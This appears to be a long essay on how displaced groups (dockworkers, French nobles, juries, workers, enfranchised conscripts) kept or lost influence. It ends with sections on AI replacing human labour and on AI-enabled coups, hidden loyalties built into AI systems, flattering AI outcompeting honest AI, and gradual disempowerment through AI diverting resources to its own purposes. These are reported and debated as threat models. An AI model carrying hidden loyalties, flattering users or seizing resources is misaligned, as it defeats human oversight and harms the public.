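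Michels drew mostly on examples that supported his argument. The best-known counterexample is the International Typographical Union (ITU), which represented printers in North America. Lipset (1988), looking back on *Union Democracy*, his 1956 book with Martin Trow and James Coleman, recalled that this large union governed itself through an elaborate democratic system. It had two active political parties, according to AcaWiki's *Union democracy*, so members who disliked their leaders had an experienced alternative.

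The International Typographical Union (ITU) shows that a union can avoid oligarchy, but one case cannot show that oligarchy is rare. *Union Democracy* (Strauss, 1991), a later review of the research, finds that most unions have a core of active volunteers who can restrain local leaders. Strauss suggests judging a union by whether members can oppose the leadership without serious consequences. He also notes that the ITU had a poor record on openness to women and minorities. The union's democracy could not protect its members' trade, and it dissolved in 1986, after computers had taken over much of the typesetting.

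Members sometimes regain control with outside help. After two former presidents of the United Auto Workers were convicted of corruption, a settlement with the US government gave members a referendum on how to choose their leaders. Members voted in 2021 to elect their leaders directly, and in 2023 they narrowly replaced the sitting president.

### French nobles without duties

The French Revolution attacked feudal dues, which were lighter in France than in most of Europe. In parts of Germany a peasant still owed his lord three days' work a week and could not leave without permission. French peasants had been free for centuries, and many owned land. In *The State of Society in France Before the Revolution of 1789* (1856), Tocqueville tried to explain why they nevertheless hated the dues more than peasants elsewhere did.

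His answer was that French nobles had stopped governing. By the eighteenth century, parish officers assessed taxes, repaired the church and managed village property. The peasants elected some of these officers, and the *intendant*, the king's chief official in the province, appointed others. The lord did not supervise them. Intendants told their deputies to treat the lord as merely the village's principal inhabitant. He kept some rights to administer justice, but valued them more for the income than for the authority.

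The lord also kept his other sources of income. A peasant who bought a field owed him a fee on the sale and often a yearly payment afterwards. The peasant might also have to grind his grain at the lord's mill, and he could not kill the lord's game when it ate his crops. Peasants had put up with such burdens when nobles kept order, judged disputes and helped the poor. Tocqueville argued that once nobles stopped doing these things, the same payments looked like robbery. A peasant who owned his land felt all of them, while a tenant could deduct some from his rent and might barely have noticed those.

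Nobles were also exempt from the *taille*, the main direct tax, which had risen about tenfold in two centuries. As they lost their local duties, many moved to Paris or other towns. Tocqueville thought even those who stayed came to see their tenants mainly as debtors. He made an exception for Anjou, where an intendant had complained that nobles preferred living among their peasants to serving at court. Part of Anjou joined the Vendée revolt of 1793, in which peasants and nobles fought together for the monarchy.

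Historians have since disputed much of this. William Beik found that royal officials in Languedoc governed by bargaining with local elites and sharing tax revenue with them. Intendants had small staffs and were usually nobles themselves. Jeremy Hayhoe found that lords' courts in Burgundy still settled many village disputes in the eighteenth century. Nobles also paid some newer taxes, though often less than their share. The Vendée revolt began over conscription and the treatment of priests, and peasants had to persuade some nobles to lead it.

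The link between duties and toleration has held up better. John Markoff's study of the grievance lists that villages drew up in 1789 found that villagers tended to want the lords' dues abolished but royal taxes, which paid for a government they needed, only reformed. In August 1789 the National Assembly ended some dues outright and told peasants to buy their way out of others. This buyout failed because many peasants refused to pay and nobody with power still had a reason to make them. In 1793 the revolutionary government canceled the remaining dues without compensation.

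### The disappearing jury

Juries let ordinary people decide cases that judges and prosecutors would otherwise control. The legal scholar Marc Galanter showed in *The Vanishing Trial* (2004) that this had become rare in the United States. Juries decided 5.5% of the civil cases that federal courts closed in 1962 and 1.2% in 2002. The share fell partly because the number of cases grew fivefold, but the number of civil trials, with or without a jury, also fell by about a fifth. By 2013 the jury's share was about 0.8%. In federal criminal courts, about 15% of defendants went to trial in 1962, under 5% in 2002 and 2.3% in 2022.

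Most criminal cases now end in a plea bargain, in which the defendant admits guilt in return for a lighter sentence. Suppose a defendant faces two years in prison if convicted and thinks a jury is as likely to acquit as to convict. His expected sentence at trial is one year, so he may well refuse an offer of 18 months. If the prosecutor can add a charge that carries ten years, the expected sentence rises to five years and the same offer looks generous. The prosecutor has then in effect decided the case, with no change in the evidence. Longer sentences and mandatory minimums have made such threats more powerful.

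In civil cases, judges dismiss more claims before trial, and many contracts send disputes to private arbitrators. Lawsuits have also become slower and more expensive, so more people settle. Some of this serves the people involved, who may prefer a guaranteed result to the risk of a trial. Jurors are also badly placed to defend their role. They usually serve for only a few days, so they have no organization and little personal stake in how many trials there are.

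### Who sets interest rates

Legislatures have handed over some decisions deliberately. A government that controls interest rates may be tempted to cut them before an election, which creates jobs for a while but raises prices. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon later gave it a simple form. Let π be inflation, e the inflation people expect, and b the value the government places on the jobs that surprise inflation creates. The government chooses π to maximize:

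b(π − e) − π²/2

The government's best choice is π = b, whatever people expect. If b is 4, it chooses 4% inflation. People learn to expect 4%, so the inflation remains but doesn't surprise them or raise employment. A promise of zero inflation fails because, once people believed it, the government would gain by breaking it. Giving the decision to a central banker who does not care about gains from surprise inflation (b = 0) solves this commitment problem.

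Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, whose central banks were among the least independent. They found no clear connection between independence and growth or unemployment. But the economist Adam Posen argued that countries with strong opposition to inflation, especially from banks, may choose both low inflation and an independent central bank. Britain offers a sharper comparison over time. Investors' expectations of future inflation fell soon after a new government let the Bank of England set interest rates in 1997.

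Voters lost some control in return, because they could no longer remove the people who set interest rates. Rates affect borrowers, savers and job seekers differently, so setting them is not a purely technical choice. Michaël Aklin, Andreas Kern and Mario Negre (2021) linked greater central bank independence to higher income inequality, though many countries also deregulated their markets in the same years.

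How much control voters lost over monetary policy depends on the terms under which central banks received it. The British government still sets the inflation target, and Parliament could take back control of interest rates with an ordinary act. The European Central Bank defines its own target, and changing its mandate would require every EU member to agree. Its influence has also extended beyond interest rates. In August 2011, when Italy needed the bank to support its bonds, the bank's president and his designated successor wrote to the Italian government asking for changes to pensions, labor law and public services.

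### Monarchs who reign but do not rule

In *The English Constitution* (1867), the journalist Walter Bagehot divided government into *dignified* parts, chiefly the queen, which win people's loyalty, and *efficient* parts, chiefly the cabinet, which govern. He thought people obeyed the cabinet more readily because they believed they were obeying the queen. She kept the right to be consulted, to encourage and to warn.

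British monarchs lost the power to govern because they needed money from Parliament and ministers who could win votes there. In 1760 George III gave up the income from Crown lands in return for a fixed annual payment. In 1834 his son William IV dismissed a government he disliked, but its replacement failed to win a majority at the next election, and within months he had to take the old ministers back.

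Unlike the French nobles, British monarchs kept a role that many people valued, and they did not collect a fee whenever someone sold land. They also kept some influence. By custom, ministers ask for royal consent before Parliament passes bills that affect the Crown's interests. *The Guardian* reported in 2021 that more than 1,000 bills had gone through this process under Elizabeth II, and that in 1973 her lawyer had pressed ministers to change a bill that might have revealed her private wealth.

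Formal authority can also become real again in a crisis. When Spanish officers seized parliament in February 1981, King Juan Carlos, the commander in chief, ordered the army to stay loyal, and the coup collapsed. In Liechtenstein, Prince Hans-Adam II threatened to move to Austria unless voters accepted a constitution that strengthened his powers. They approved it in 2003 with 64% of the vote. He had great personal wealth and could credibly threaten to leave, advantages most figureheads lack.

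### Taking decisions back

Elected leaders can regain control quickly when the law lets them replace the experts. In 2018, Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, gained the power to appoint central bank governors by decree, and he dismissed three of them between 2019 and 2021. The bank then cut interest rates while inflation was rising. Official inflation passed 85% in October 2022, partly because of higher world energy prices. Erdoğan still needed officials whom investors trusted, and after winning re-election in 2023 he appointed new ones, who raised the main rate from 8.5% to 50%.

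The US Congress has found it harder to take back power it gave to agencies. It can give an agency power by a simple majority if the president agrees, but a president who likes having that power can veto a bill to take it back. Congress used to reserve the right to cancel agency decisions on its own, until the Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional in 1983. A 1996 law created a faster procedure for canceling new regulations, but the president must still sign each cancellation. Congress used the procedure successfully only once before 2017, then 16 times in 2017 and 2018, when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. One of the canceled rules would have stopped banks from using arbitration clauses to block group lawsuits.

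The Supreme Court intervened more broadly in June 2024. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, it overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, and told judges to decide for themselves what laws mean. Fishing companies had objected to a rule that made them pay for federal observers on their boats, which the law did not clearly require. Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker had found that agencies won about 77% of the appeals court disputes in which judges applied *Chevron*, and about 39% of those in which judges decided the law's meaning themselves. The cases differed in other ways, so *Chevron* did not account for the whole gap.

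Agencies have since lost some important cases. In January 2025 an appeals court struck down federal *net neutrality* rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. But in July 2025 a judge in Rhode Island upheld the observer rule after reading the fishing law without deferring to the agency. Congress can still expressly leave a decision to an agency, and in 2025 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to one such arrangement, a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service. The immediate effect of *Loper Bright* was to shift power from agencies to federal judges, who are unelected, and legislators gain power only if they write clearer laws.

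The Supreme Court has strengthened the right to a jury, but juries have not regained much of their work. In 2000 it ruled that a jury must find most facts that raise a sentence above the legal maximum. In 2024 it gave people accused of securities fraud the right to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks a fine. The first ruling did not stop the decline in criminal trials, because defendants could still give up that right in plea bargains. French nobles also recovered only part of their former position after the monarchy returned in 1814. Some got back confiscated land that the state had not sold, and many held office, but the king kept the centralized administration and did not restore their feudal rights.

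To take back more decisions, Congress would also need people who understood them. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on science, and the House cut its committee staff by about a third. Members have since had to rely more on agencies and lobbyists for technical knowledge. If they relied on AI systems instead, they could be just as unable to check the advice.

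## What helped displaced groups keep influence

Congress still has its legal powers, even where it lacks the knowledge to use them. Most other groups also kept something when people stopped needing them, and the table shows what they kept and what happened to these groups.

| Group | What others stopped needing, or what it lost | Levers left | Income | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft horses | Pulling and hauling | None | Owners stopped raising them | Never had any |
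| Colonized peoples | Military alliances, bison, ranch work | Few; strikes and outside supporters in Australia | Mostly fell | Mostly collapsed; Aboriginal Australians later won land rights |
| European peasants (English farm laborers) | Common land, winter threshing | Riots | Fell for many | Helped others win the vote in 1832 |
| Guild masters and hand-loom weavers | Legal monopoly; hand weaving | Masters' workshops; weavers' numbers | Masters lost extra profits; weavers' pay collapsed | Masters lost their privileges; weavers won very little |
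| Samurai and British aristocrats | Fighting; holding office | Samurai's education and connections; aristocrats' property and House of Lords | Mixed for samurai; most peers stayed rich | Former samurai ran the new state; aristocrats slowly lost control |
| Black farm workers in the US South | Cotton picking | Migration, courts, organization, later the vote | Many who stayed were poor | Rose |
| Citizens of oil states | Taxes | Threat of revolt; the vote in Norway | Ranged from generous benefits to very little | Weak in autocracies, strong in Norway |
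| Industrial workers | Factory and mining work | Votes, unions | Fell or grew slowly for many; dockworkers stayed well paid | Politicians courted them but rarely restored their incomes |
| Farmers and pensioners | Much of farming's economic role; pensioners' work | Votes, organization, farmers' road blockades | Public money supports it | Strong, except for Greek pensioners in the debt crisis |
| French nobles, juries and legislatures | Local government, verdicts, technical decisions | Legal rights | Nobles kept their dues until the Revolution | Much of it passed to officials, prosecutors and central bankers |

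Displaced groups might have kept influence because they were already organized, could leave, received compensation or had legal rights. Their income and influence often moved in different directions, so what protects one may not protect the other.

### Organization

West Coast dockworkers had a strong union before containers arrived, and they won a share of the savings. British miners also had a strong union, but they lost once power stations had stockpiled enough coal. Governments also abolished guilds that had been organized for centuries.

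*Democracy and the Class Struggle* (Marxist Sociology, 2019), the sociologist Adaner Usmani's summary of his research on dozens of countries, helps explain the difference. Countries where a larger share of working-age people worked in manufacturing, mining, construction and transport tended to become more democratic, while a strong landlord class held democracy back. Usmani argues that a rich person can put pressure on a government alone, by not investing, but workers have to act together. This is easier in a large factory than on scattered farms. His measure counts workers rather than union members, so it can't separate the effect of their ability to organize from the effect of the damage a strike would do.

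For *Who Revolts?* (2019), Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig collected data on who took part in opposition movements around the world between 1900 and 2006. Movements dominated by industrial workers led to democracy more often than other movements, while the evidence on middle-class movements was mixed. Peasant movements rarely led to democratic reforms, according to the Oslo research institute PRIO, perhaps because peasants lacked the power or the motivation. PRIO also notes that during the Arab Spring, organized labor in Tunisia belonged to a broad coalition that helped bring about democracy, while Egypt's movement consisted mainly of urban professionals. But Tunisia's unions did not stop the president from suspending parliament in 2021.

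Organization seems to strengthen a group's other sources of influence rather than replace them. Pensioners have no work to withhold, but their lobby groups can threaten politicians with lost votes. A group can also organize while it is losing economic relevance. Black Southerners built much of the civil rights movement as cotton work was disappearing.

### Exit

Leaving helped Black Southerners who moved north and English tenants after the Black Death. Leaving did less for hand-loom weavers, who were free to leave their trade but had few other jobs to go to, and for serfs in eastern Europe, where lords returned each other's runaways.

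Leaving helps a group most when someone else wants its members. From 1693 Spanish Florida offered freedom to people who escaped slavery in the British colonies and converted to Catholicism. It later enlisted some of them in its militia to help defend its border against the British. New states on the American frontier needed settlers. The economic historians Stanley Engerman and Kenneth Sokoloff found that these states generally let white men without property vote sooner than the older states did.

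In all these cases, the people who left were still useful somewhere else. Leaving therefore protects people well when one employer or ruler stops needing them, but very little when nobody else needs them either.

### Armies and the vote

Legal rights might protect people after they stop being useful, but governments have often granted those rights when they needed something from the people who received them. Military service is the best-studied example of such a need.

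Before railroads, no government could have supplied an army of millions. Armies fed themselves largely from the land they passed through, and Napoleon's had to keep moving partly to avoid running out of food. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, argue that railroads made mass armies possible and that precision weapons later made them less useful. They compiled wartime army sizes for 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000.

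After 1859, when France first made major use of railroads in a war, armies were on average about 2 million men larger, and the share of the population in uniform was 2.1 percentage points higher. That share fell by about 2 points after 1970, when cruise missiles were becoming practical. The French Revolution, which many scholars credit with creating the mass army, made no clear difference to the size of the average great power's military.

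Governments that wanted large armies might have built more railroads, which would make the effect of railroads look larger than it was. But most governments that expected war took control of existing lines rather than laying more track. The evidence about precision weapons is weaker, because the great powers fought few wars after 1970 and many also had nuclear weapons.

A government can force men into an army but can't easily make them fight well. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008) uses this problem to explain why rulers might offer conscripts political rights. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) tested the link using data from 1817 onward on countries where some men still could not vote. Without conscription, the chance that a country would give more men the vote in a given year was about 1.5%, whether or not it was at war. With conscription, the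 chance was 2.3% in peacetime and 11.9% in wartime. At these rates, a country with conscription would have about a 40% chance of extending the vote during a four-year war, compared with 6% for a country without it.

Ingesson and colleagues think governments offered the vote in exchange for dangerous service. If governments had instead acted out of fear of armed men returning from war, conscription should also have made countries more likely to become democracies just after wars, but they found no such effect. Canada openly made this kind of exchange in 1917, when it needed support for conscription and gave the vote to everyone serving in its armed forces, including nurses and soldiers under 21.

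The study covers only 47 extensions of the vote, so its wartime estimate must rest on few cases. Fear of revolt also mattered. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) finds robust evidence that it widened voting rights in Europe between 1820 and 1938, and some evidence that war did too.

Conscription made no difference to women's suffrage, as one would expect, since few countries drafted women. In 44% of the countries that granted women the vote, women gained it gradually, after some men already had it. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, argues that politicians in these countries supported women's suffrage when they faced serious competition and expected women to vote for them. A group can therefore win rights because politicians want its votes, even if nobody needs it to fight.

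### Do rights outlast the need for people?

The Vietnam draft helped persuade Congress and the states to lower the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971. The draft ended two years later, but the voting age stayed at 18. Many other democracies have also ended conscription without taking away anyone's vote. These cases are good evidence that a right can outlast the reason for granting it, although these governments still needed young people's work and taxes.

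Governments can also take rights away. In 1922 Hungary's government cut the share of the population that could vote from about two-fifths to less than a third, and it ended the secret ballot in most rural areas. After a short-lived Communist government collapsed in 1919, its opponents had crushed the left, so few people could defend the wider vote. Black Southerners lost the vote after 1890 even though planters badly needed their labor. A group without economic relevance can keep influence through the vote, but only if politicians compete for its support and someone can stop the government from taking the vote away.

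### Compensation

Samurai, dockworkers and British army officers were all paid for giving up a privilege, but cotton pickers got nothing when they lost their work. When Britain abolished slavery, it likewise compensated the powerful slave owners rather than the enslaved people, who had suffered most.

The Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 granted slave owners £20 million, or 40% of government spending that year (Baker 2024, *1833 Slavery Abolition Act*). The act freed more than 800,000 people, so owners received roughly £25 per person freed. The freed people received nothing. The act also required all of them except young children to work for their former owners without pay for up to six years, though this "apprenticeship" ended early, in 1838. The historian Hilary Beckles estimates that this labor was worth another £27 million, according to *Unequal*, an article on the website of the law firm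 Leigh Day.

The slave owners won this payment just after losing much of their strength in Parliament. The Reform Act of 1832 abolished most of the small boroughs where they had got allies elected, and voters then elected more than 200 candidates who had promised to support immediate abolition. But the owners could still appeal to the widely held belief that the state should pay for property it took. About 60,000 enslaved people had joined a revolt in Jamaica in 1831–32, and reports of its brutal suppression strengthened demands in Parliament for immediate emancipation. The revolt probably hastened their freedom, but they had no representatives when Parliament settled the terms.

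Slave owners received some of their compensation as government bonds. *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022) traced £3.4 million of these bonds and found that the owners and their agents had sold almost all of them by 1844. Once the owners had cash, they no longer depended on the government to keep a promise. The Plains nations had no such protection when they gave up land in return for yearly payments.

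Poorer groups can win compensation if governments fear them. Rasmussen and Knutsen (2022), in *Reforming to Survive*, find that the Russian Revolution of 1917 made elites in other countries more afraid of revolt, so they gave urban workers shorter hours and better social benefits. Groups with little power sometimes receive payments too, but may wait a long time. In 1988 Congress awarded $20,000 to each surviving Japanese American whom the government had interned during World War II, more than forty years after the camps closed.

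A group therefore usually needs some other source of bargaining power to win compensation. Money or property that it then owns outright can support it even if it loses that power, but may give it little say in later decisions.

### The best time to bargain

A group can usually demand the most before anyone has a substitute for it, as the dockworkers could, but its members may see no danger then. Hand-loom weavers, for example, were still well paid in 1806, when power looms were rare.

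Suppose that losing their trade would cost workers $100,000 each, and that organizing would cost each of them $10,000 in dues and lost pay. The other numbers in this table are also made up:

| Stage | Chance of replacement, as workers see it | Share of the loss a union could recover | Expected gain per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 80% | $8,000 |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | $25,000 |
| Late | 90% | 5% | $4,500 |

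Paying $10,000 to organize is worthwhile only in the middle stage. Workers could make sensible decisions at every stage and still miss their chance if that stage passed quickly.

The dockworkers avoided this problem because they already had a union, which they had built to win better pay and conditions. A group that organizes for everyday reasons can therefore be ready for a danger it did not foresee. But its opponent can choose when to confront it, as the British government did with the miners.

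### A model of political inclusion

A 2020 model, based mainly on the history of abolition and voting rights, combines many of these influences to explain when a ruling group will give another group legal protection or political representation. Rulers are less likely to do so if they profit from exploiting the group, if including it would be costly (for example, through higher taxes), or if they despise the group. They are more likely to do so if the group can resist, would make a useful ally, has support from abroad, or benefits from humanitarian values.

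The model's author concludes that excluded groups usually gained protection because they had some influence of their own, and that changing values played a smaller part than many people think. For example, slavery ended relatively early in New England, where it was not very profitable, and rulers in Prussia, Austria and Russia ended serfdom partly because they thought it weakened their armies. Values still mattered, since many British abolitionists had nothing to gain from ending slavery.

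The author is not a professional historian and asks readers to check the conclusions carefully. The model assumes that there are only two main groups and that they care mostly about their own material interests. It makes no precise predictions, and its factors can overlap. If enslaved workers could easily wreck expensive machinery, for instance, that could count as both greater resistance and lower profit from slavery. The author also built the model from these same cases, so it was bound to fit much of this history. With so many factors and no fixed weights, it could explain almost any outcome after the fact.

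### What ten cases can't show

The ten cases have a similar weakness, because people remember them for their dramatic results. Elevator operators and ice cutters lost their trades with much less political conflict. A list with more groups like these might make displacement seem less harmful, since many of the workers may have found other jobs.

Ten cases are also too few to separate the effects of six levers. If each lever is present or absent, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations. The cases also overlap. For example, English farm laborers, hand-loom weavers and aristocrats were all involved in the struggle over the 1832 Reform Act, so they are not three independent tests.

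Surviving records tend to document the powerful best. Anson and Bennett could study 13,500 transactions from a single slave compensation account. The National Archives' *The 1833 Abolition of Slavery Act and compensation claims* presents papers that record estate owners' complaints, but not the experiences of the people they had enslaved. Some groups that disappeared left hardly any records, which probably makes losing economic relevance look safer than it was.

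The larger studies of voting rights mostly examine how people gained influence while employers and armies needed them. A better test would take every occupation in an old census, such as the 1850 US census, and follow all those that later shrank, including forgotten ones. Even this would miss most of the Plains nations, because that census generally did not count Native Americans who lived under their own governments.

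## How replacement by AI would differ

Machines have never replaced people in nearly all work at once, but AI might. Some of the ways AI differs from the ten historical cases make it more threatening than any of them, while others give people advantages that weavers and cotton pickers lacked.

Little of this has happened so far. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, report that labor's share of US output fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. That decline came before modern AI systems, and economists attribute it partly to trade, weaker unions and less competition among firms. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that since late 2022, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the American occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% relative to less exposed occupations. A large Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard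 found no measurable effect of AI on pay or hours through 2024. Both studies cover weaker systems than today's, and they suggest early trouble for some young workers, far short of general replacement.

### No other trade to move to

Weavers' children could work in factories, and sharecroppers could leave for Chicago. Drawing on the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI could close off such routes to other work. Calculators replaced manual arithmetic, but people still had to decide which calculations to do. An AI system that can also make that decision leaves people less higher-level work to move into.

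*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy where enough computing power can do any job. To keep growing, the economy needs more *bottleneck* work, such as producing energy or advancing science, but not more *supplementary* work, which might include hospitality, the arts and, Restrepo suggests, academic economics. Machines eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, while some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

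Comparative advantage doesn't prevent AI from replacing workers. The number of workers is roughly fixed while compute keeps growing, so any bottleneck work left only to people would soon hold back everything else. It would then pay to use machines for that work too.

A worker whose job machines can do is worth the compute that he or she saves. If c is the compute needed to do the job and A is what one unit of compute adds to output, the wage is A × c. With N such workers and Q units of machine compute, labor's share of income is:

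cN / (Q + cN)

Suppose a machine needs 100 units of compute to do one worker's job and each unit adds $600 a year, so the wage is $60,000. With 100 million workers, human work equals 10 billion units. If machines supply another 10 billion, workers receive half of all income. If machines supply 990 billion, workers receive 1%, though each still earns $60,000. People doing supplementary work earn less than the cost of the compute needed to replace them, because otherwise machines would do that work too.

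Restrepo concludes that average wages would end up higher than before AI, while labor's share of income would approach zero. People could therefore be well paid but have almost no economic relevance. In the example, a general strike would at first halve output, but later would reduce it by only 1%.

These are long-run results for a competitive economy, and many people can be worse off than the average suggests. The model also leaves out land. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI businesses could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, which would make necessities unaffordable. A wage of $60,000 doesn't cover rent of $70,000, just as a horse's work could have some value and still not cover its upkeep.

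Autor and Kausik give a reason for optimism about the nearer future, which is that wages can rise even as labor's share of output falls. The hourly wage equals labor's share multiplied by output per hour, so if the share falls from 60% to 50% while output per hour rises from $100 to $130, the wage rises from $60 to $65. They estimate that further automation would raise average wages in all twelve rich countries they studied, and that the falling share contributed about 16% of American wage growth between 1954 and 2019. But they used data from decades when machines still needed many workers, and they assume that firms compete. They also warn that democracy could suffer if workers own little of the capital that replaces them.

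### Soldiers and officials who would not refuse

Rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. AI could remove this protection, according to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Its examples include soldiers who refused to join coups and officials who resigned during the Watergate scandal. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered the attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned instead. A third official obeyed, but the resignations caused a public outcry, and Nixon left office ten months later.

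The report describes three ways this could happen:

- **Open loyalty:** An army might buy robots that its suppliers have trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first.
- **Hidden loyalty:** The head of an AI company might have its systems secretly build loyalty to him into the next generation, which would pass it on until it reached military systems.
- **Exclusive access:** A few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons or break into military networks.

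Coups have sometimes succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening, so the plotters might need to control only part of an army. Afterwards they could use AI to replace striking workers and even their own supporters.

Human refusal has been an unreliable protection, though. Cavalry rode into the crowd at Peterloo, and soldiers fired on the Chartists. Machines could in principle do better, since developers could train them to reject illegal orders and they would not fear punishment. Forethought also recommends buying military AI from several suppliers, having independent experts check it for hidden loyalties, and letting no single person command enough machines to seize power. It thinks such measures could make the risk very low. But the leaders who would have to accept these limits are often the people the limits are meant to restrain. Forethought hopes they will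 agree now, while none of them can be sure who would end up in control.

### Fewer allies, and no way to join the winners

Displaced groups have often received help from people who were doing well. Northern factories hired Black Southerners, and northern politicians wanted their votes. Unions and city voters supported the Gurindji strikers. If AI replaced workers everywhere, no employer or government would have much reason to recruit them.

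The same breadth could make resistance stronger. In 1832 the British government could win over the middle class and leave the weavers out. Dividing people this way would be harder if accountants, programmers and truck drivers lost their work together. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that displaced professionals may also be better at organizing than workers displaced by earlier machines. But he expects some people to side with the AI industry because their own jobs or investments depend on it. He also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds, with Europe's job protections and China's controls producing different results from America's lighter rules, so some outside allies might remain for a while.

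People have also escaped decline by joining the group that replaced them. Former samurai became officials in the new state, and British landowners married their children into business families. People cannot join AI systems through retraining or marriage, but they can own the systems and receive the profits. Kulveit and colleagues disagree with their critics mainly about whether ownership would keep people in charge.

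### Would all people lose power, or only most?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts much of the argument that ordinary citizens would lose power but doubts that everyone would. He argues that people would stop earning wages, but the profits would go to the machines' human owners, who could have AI systems invest for them. Competition gives a firm no obvious reason to let its AI systems own anything. Even if the systems earned wages, they would be so easy to copy that their pay might barely cover the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left.

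Davidson also doesn't see how presidents and heads of AI companies could lose control if they had solved *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. There would be few of them, and honest AI advisers could warn them. They would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. He guesses that all people losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

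For most people, losing power to AI may differ little from losing it to a small group of humans. A farm worker who lost the vote to a few hundred planters was no better off because the planters were human. But the difference matters for prevention, because stopping a small group from seizing power requires different methods from stopping a gradual loss of power that nobody intends.

In his reply, Kulveit distinguishes formal power from real power. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. Kulveit expects AI systems in government to serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge. If they did serve one person, such as the US president, the country would have become a dictatorship.

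One reader objected that British kings did not lose their power gradually and unnoticed. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688. Later kings gave up power peacefully partly because they knew what had happened to those two. On this reading, the history of the monarchy looks more like an overt AI takeover, followed by surrender elsewhere, than a gradual loss of power. The objection is fair about the early losses, but it doesn't show that a nominal owner must stay in control.

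Another of the paper's authors doubts that leaders would cooperate. A leader might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards, and rivals would then have to accept similar terms to keep up. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate might fail to agree on how to share the gains. Davidson answers that leaders could hand power to AI systems that represented their interests, so the scenario still depends on misalignment. The author replies that a safe system might exist and still lose out to a more capable, less safe one.

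They also disagree about culture. Davidson expects people to keep control of it because they would be the customers. Kulveit points out that culture shapes what customers want, and that people with very little money already influence the very rich through anonymous social media accounts.

Davidson then tried to make the strongest case for the view he had criticized. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs. Their systems do not seek power but are not fully aligned. Customers prefer systems that flatter them, and companies stop offering ones that give unwelcome warnings. To compete, people have to use AI that diverts more and more resources to its own purposes. Davidson found the scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still thought it unlikely to go that far.

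The economist Tyler Cowen raised different objections, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. Cowen asked when humans had ever been in control, and argued that AI systems in rival countries would check each other rather than combine against people. Mowshowitz replies that people could lose control even if the systems did not combine. Companies and governments that let AI act without waiting for human approval would beat those that did not, so competition would take decisions away from people. He also doubts that AI systems would stay under their owners' control. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, describes how an owner might loosen control voluntarily, by letting an AI system that runs a successful company spend some of the profits on its own goals, as a kind of salary.

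Mowshowitz gives a good reason to expect people to supervise AI less, but they would not necessarily lose the profits. Many shareholders today know almost nothing about the companies they own, yet they can rely on courts to protect their claims. Whether people would lose the profits from AI therefore depends on whether courts would keep protecting such claims.

### Would property rights outlast human labor?

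Property is worth little unless the state enforces property rights, and Kulveit argues that people without wages would rely on that enforcement more heavily. Davidson asks why they would, since owners already depend on the state completely. The best answer is that a worker who loses his savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses a pension may have nothing. If nobody could earn a living, the loss from one confiscation or bad investment could be permanent.

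*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares ways to share the income from AI by how much control each gives people over the machines that produce it. The table adapts this comparison.

| Scheme | What people receive | What they could use to defend it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Cash from the government | Votes |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from shares that the state owns | Votes, and the state's power as a shareholder |
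| Universal basic capital | Their own shares | Votes in elections and in companies |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Shares, plus a device that can shut down particular machines | All of these, and the power to stop production |

A company that moves abroad may escape the taxes that pay for a basic income, but it would still owe dividends to its shareholders. The kill switch is meant to serve as a substitute for the strike. Trammell and Ho know that it sounds cartoonish and could be dangerous, and they include it mainly to show how far control could go. The switches would have to be protected against hackers and careless owners. A government strong enough to ignore its voters might also disable them before anyone used them.

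Trammell and Ho also think people may exaggerate how fragile government payments are. Rich countries already support many people whose work has little market value. A rich person who cheats on his taxes faces courts and police funded by other rich people's taxes, so each of them keeps paying. Nothing in principle requires the people who receive the money to work. But this arrangement protects the poor only if supporting them remains one of the rules, and owners could agree to end the payments while still protecting each other's property.

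Another proposal would give AI systems their own reasons to obey the law. They could make contracts, own property and pay moderate taxes, some of which would support people. Americans with good salaries already pay a large part of their income to support retirees they don't know. They do so mostly because breaking the law or leaving the country would be worse for them, which might not be true if the tax were 99%. People also start with nearly all the factories, power supplies and computers. AI-run firms could grow faster by renting these than by building their own outside the law, so firms that cooperated would outgrow the rest.

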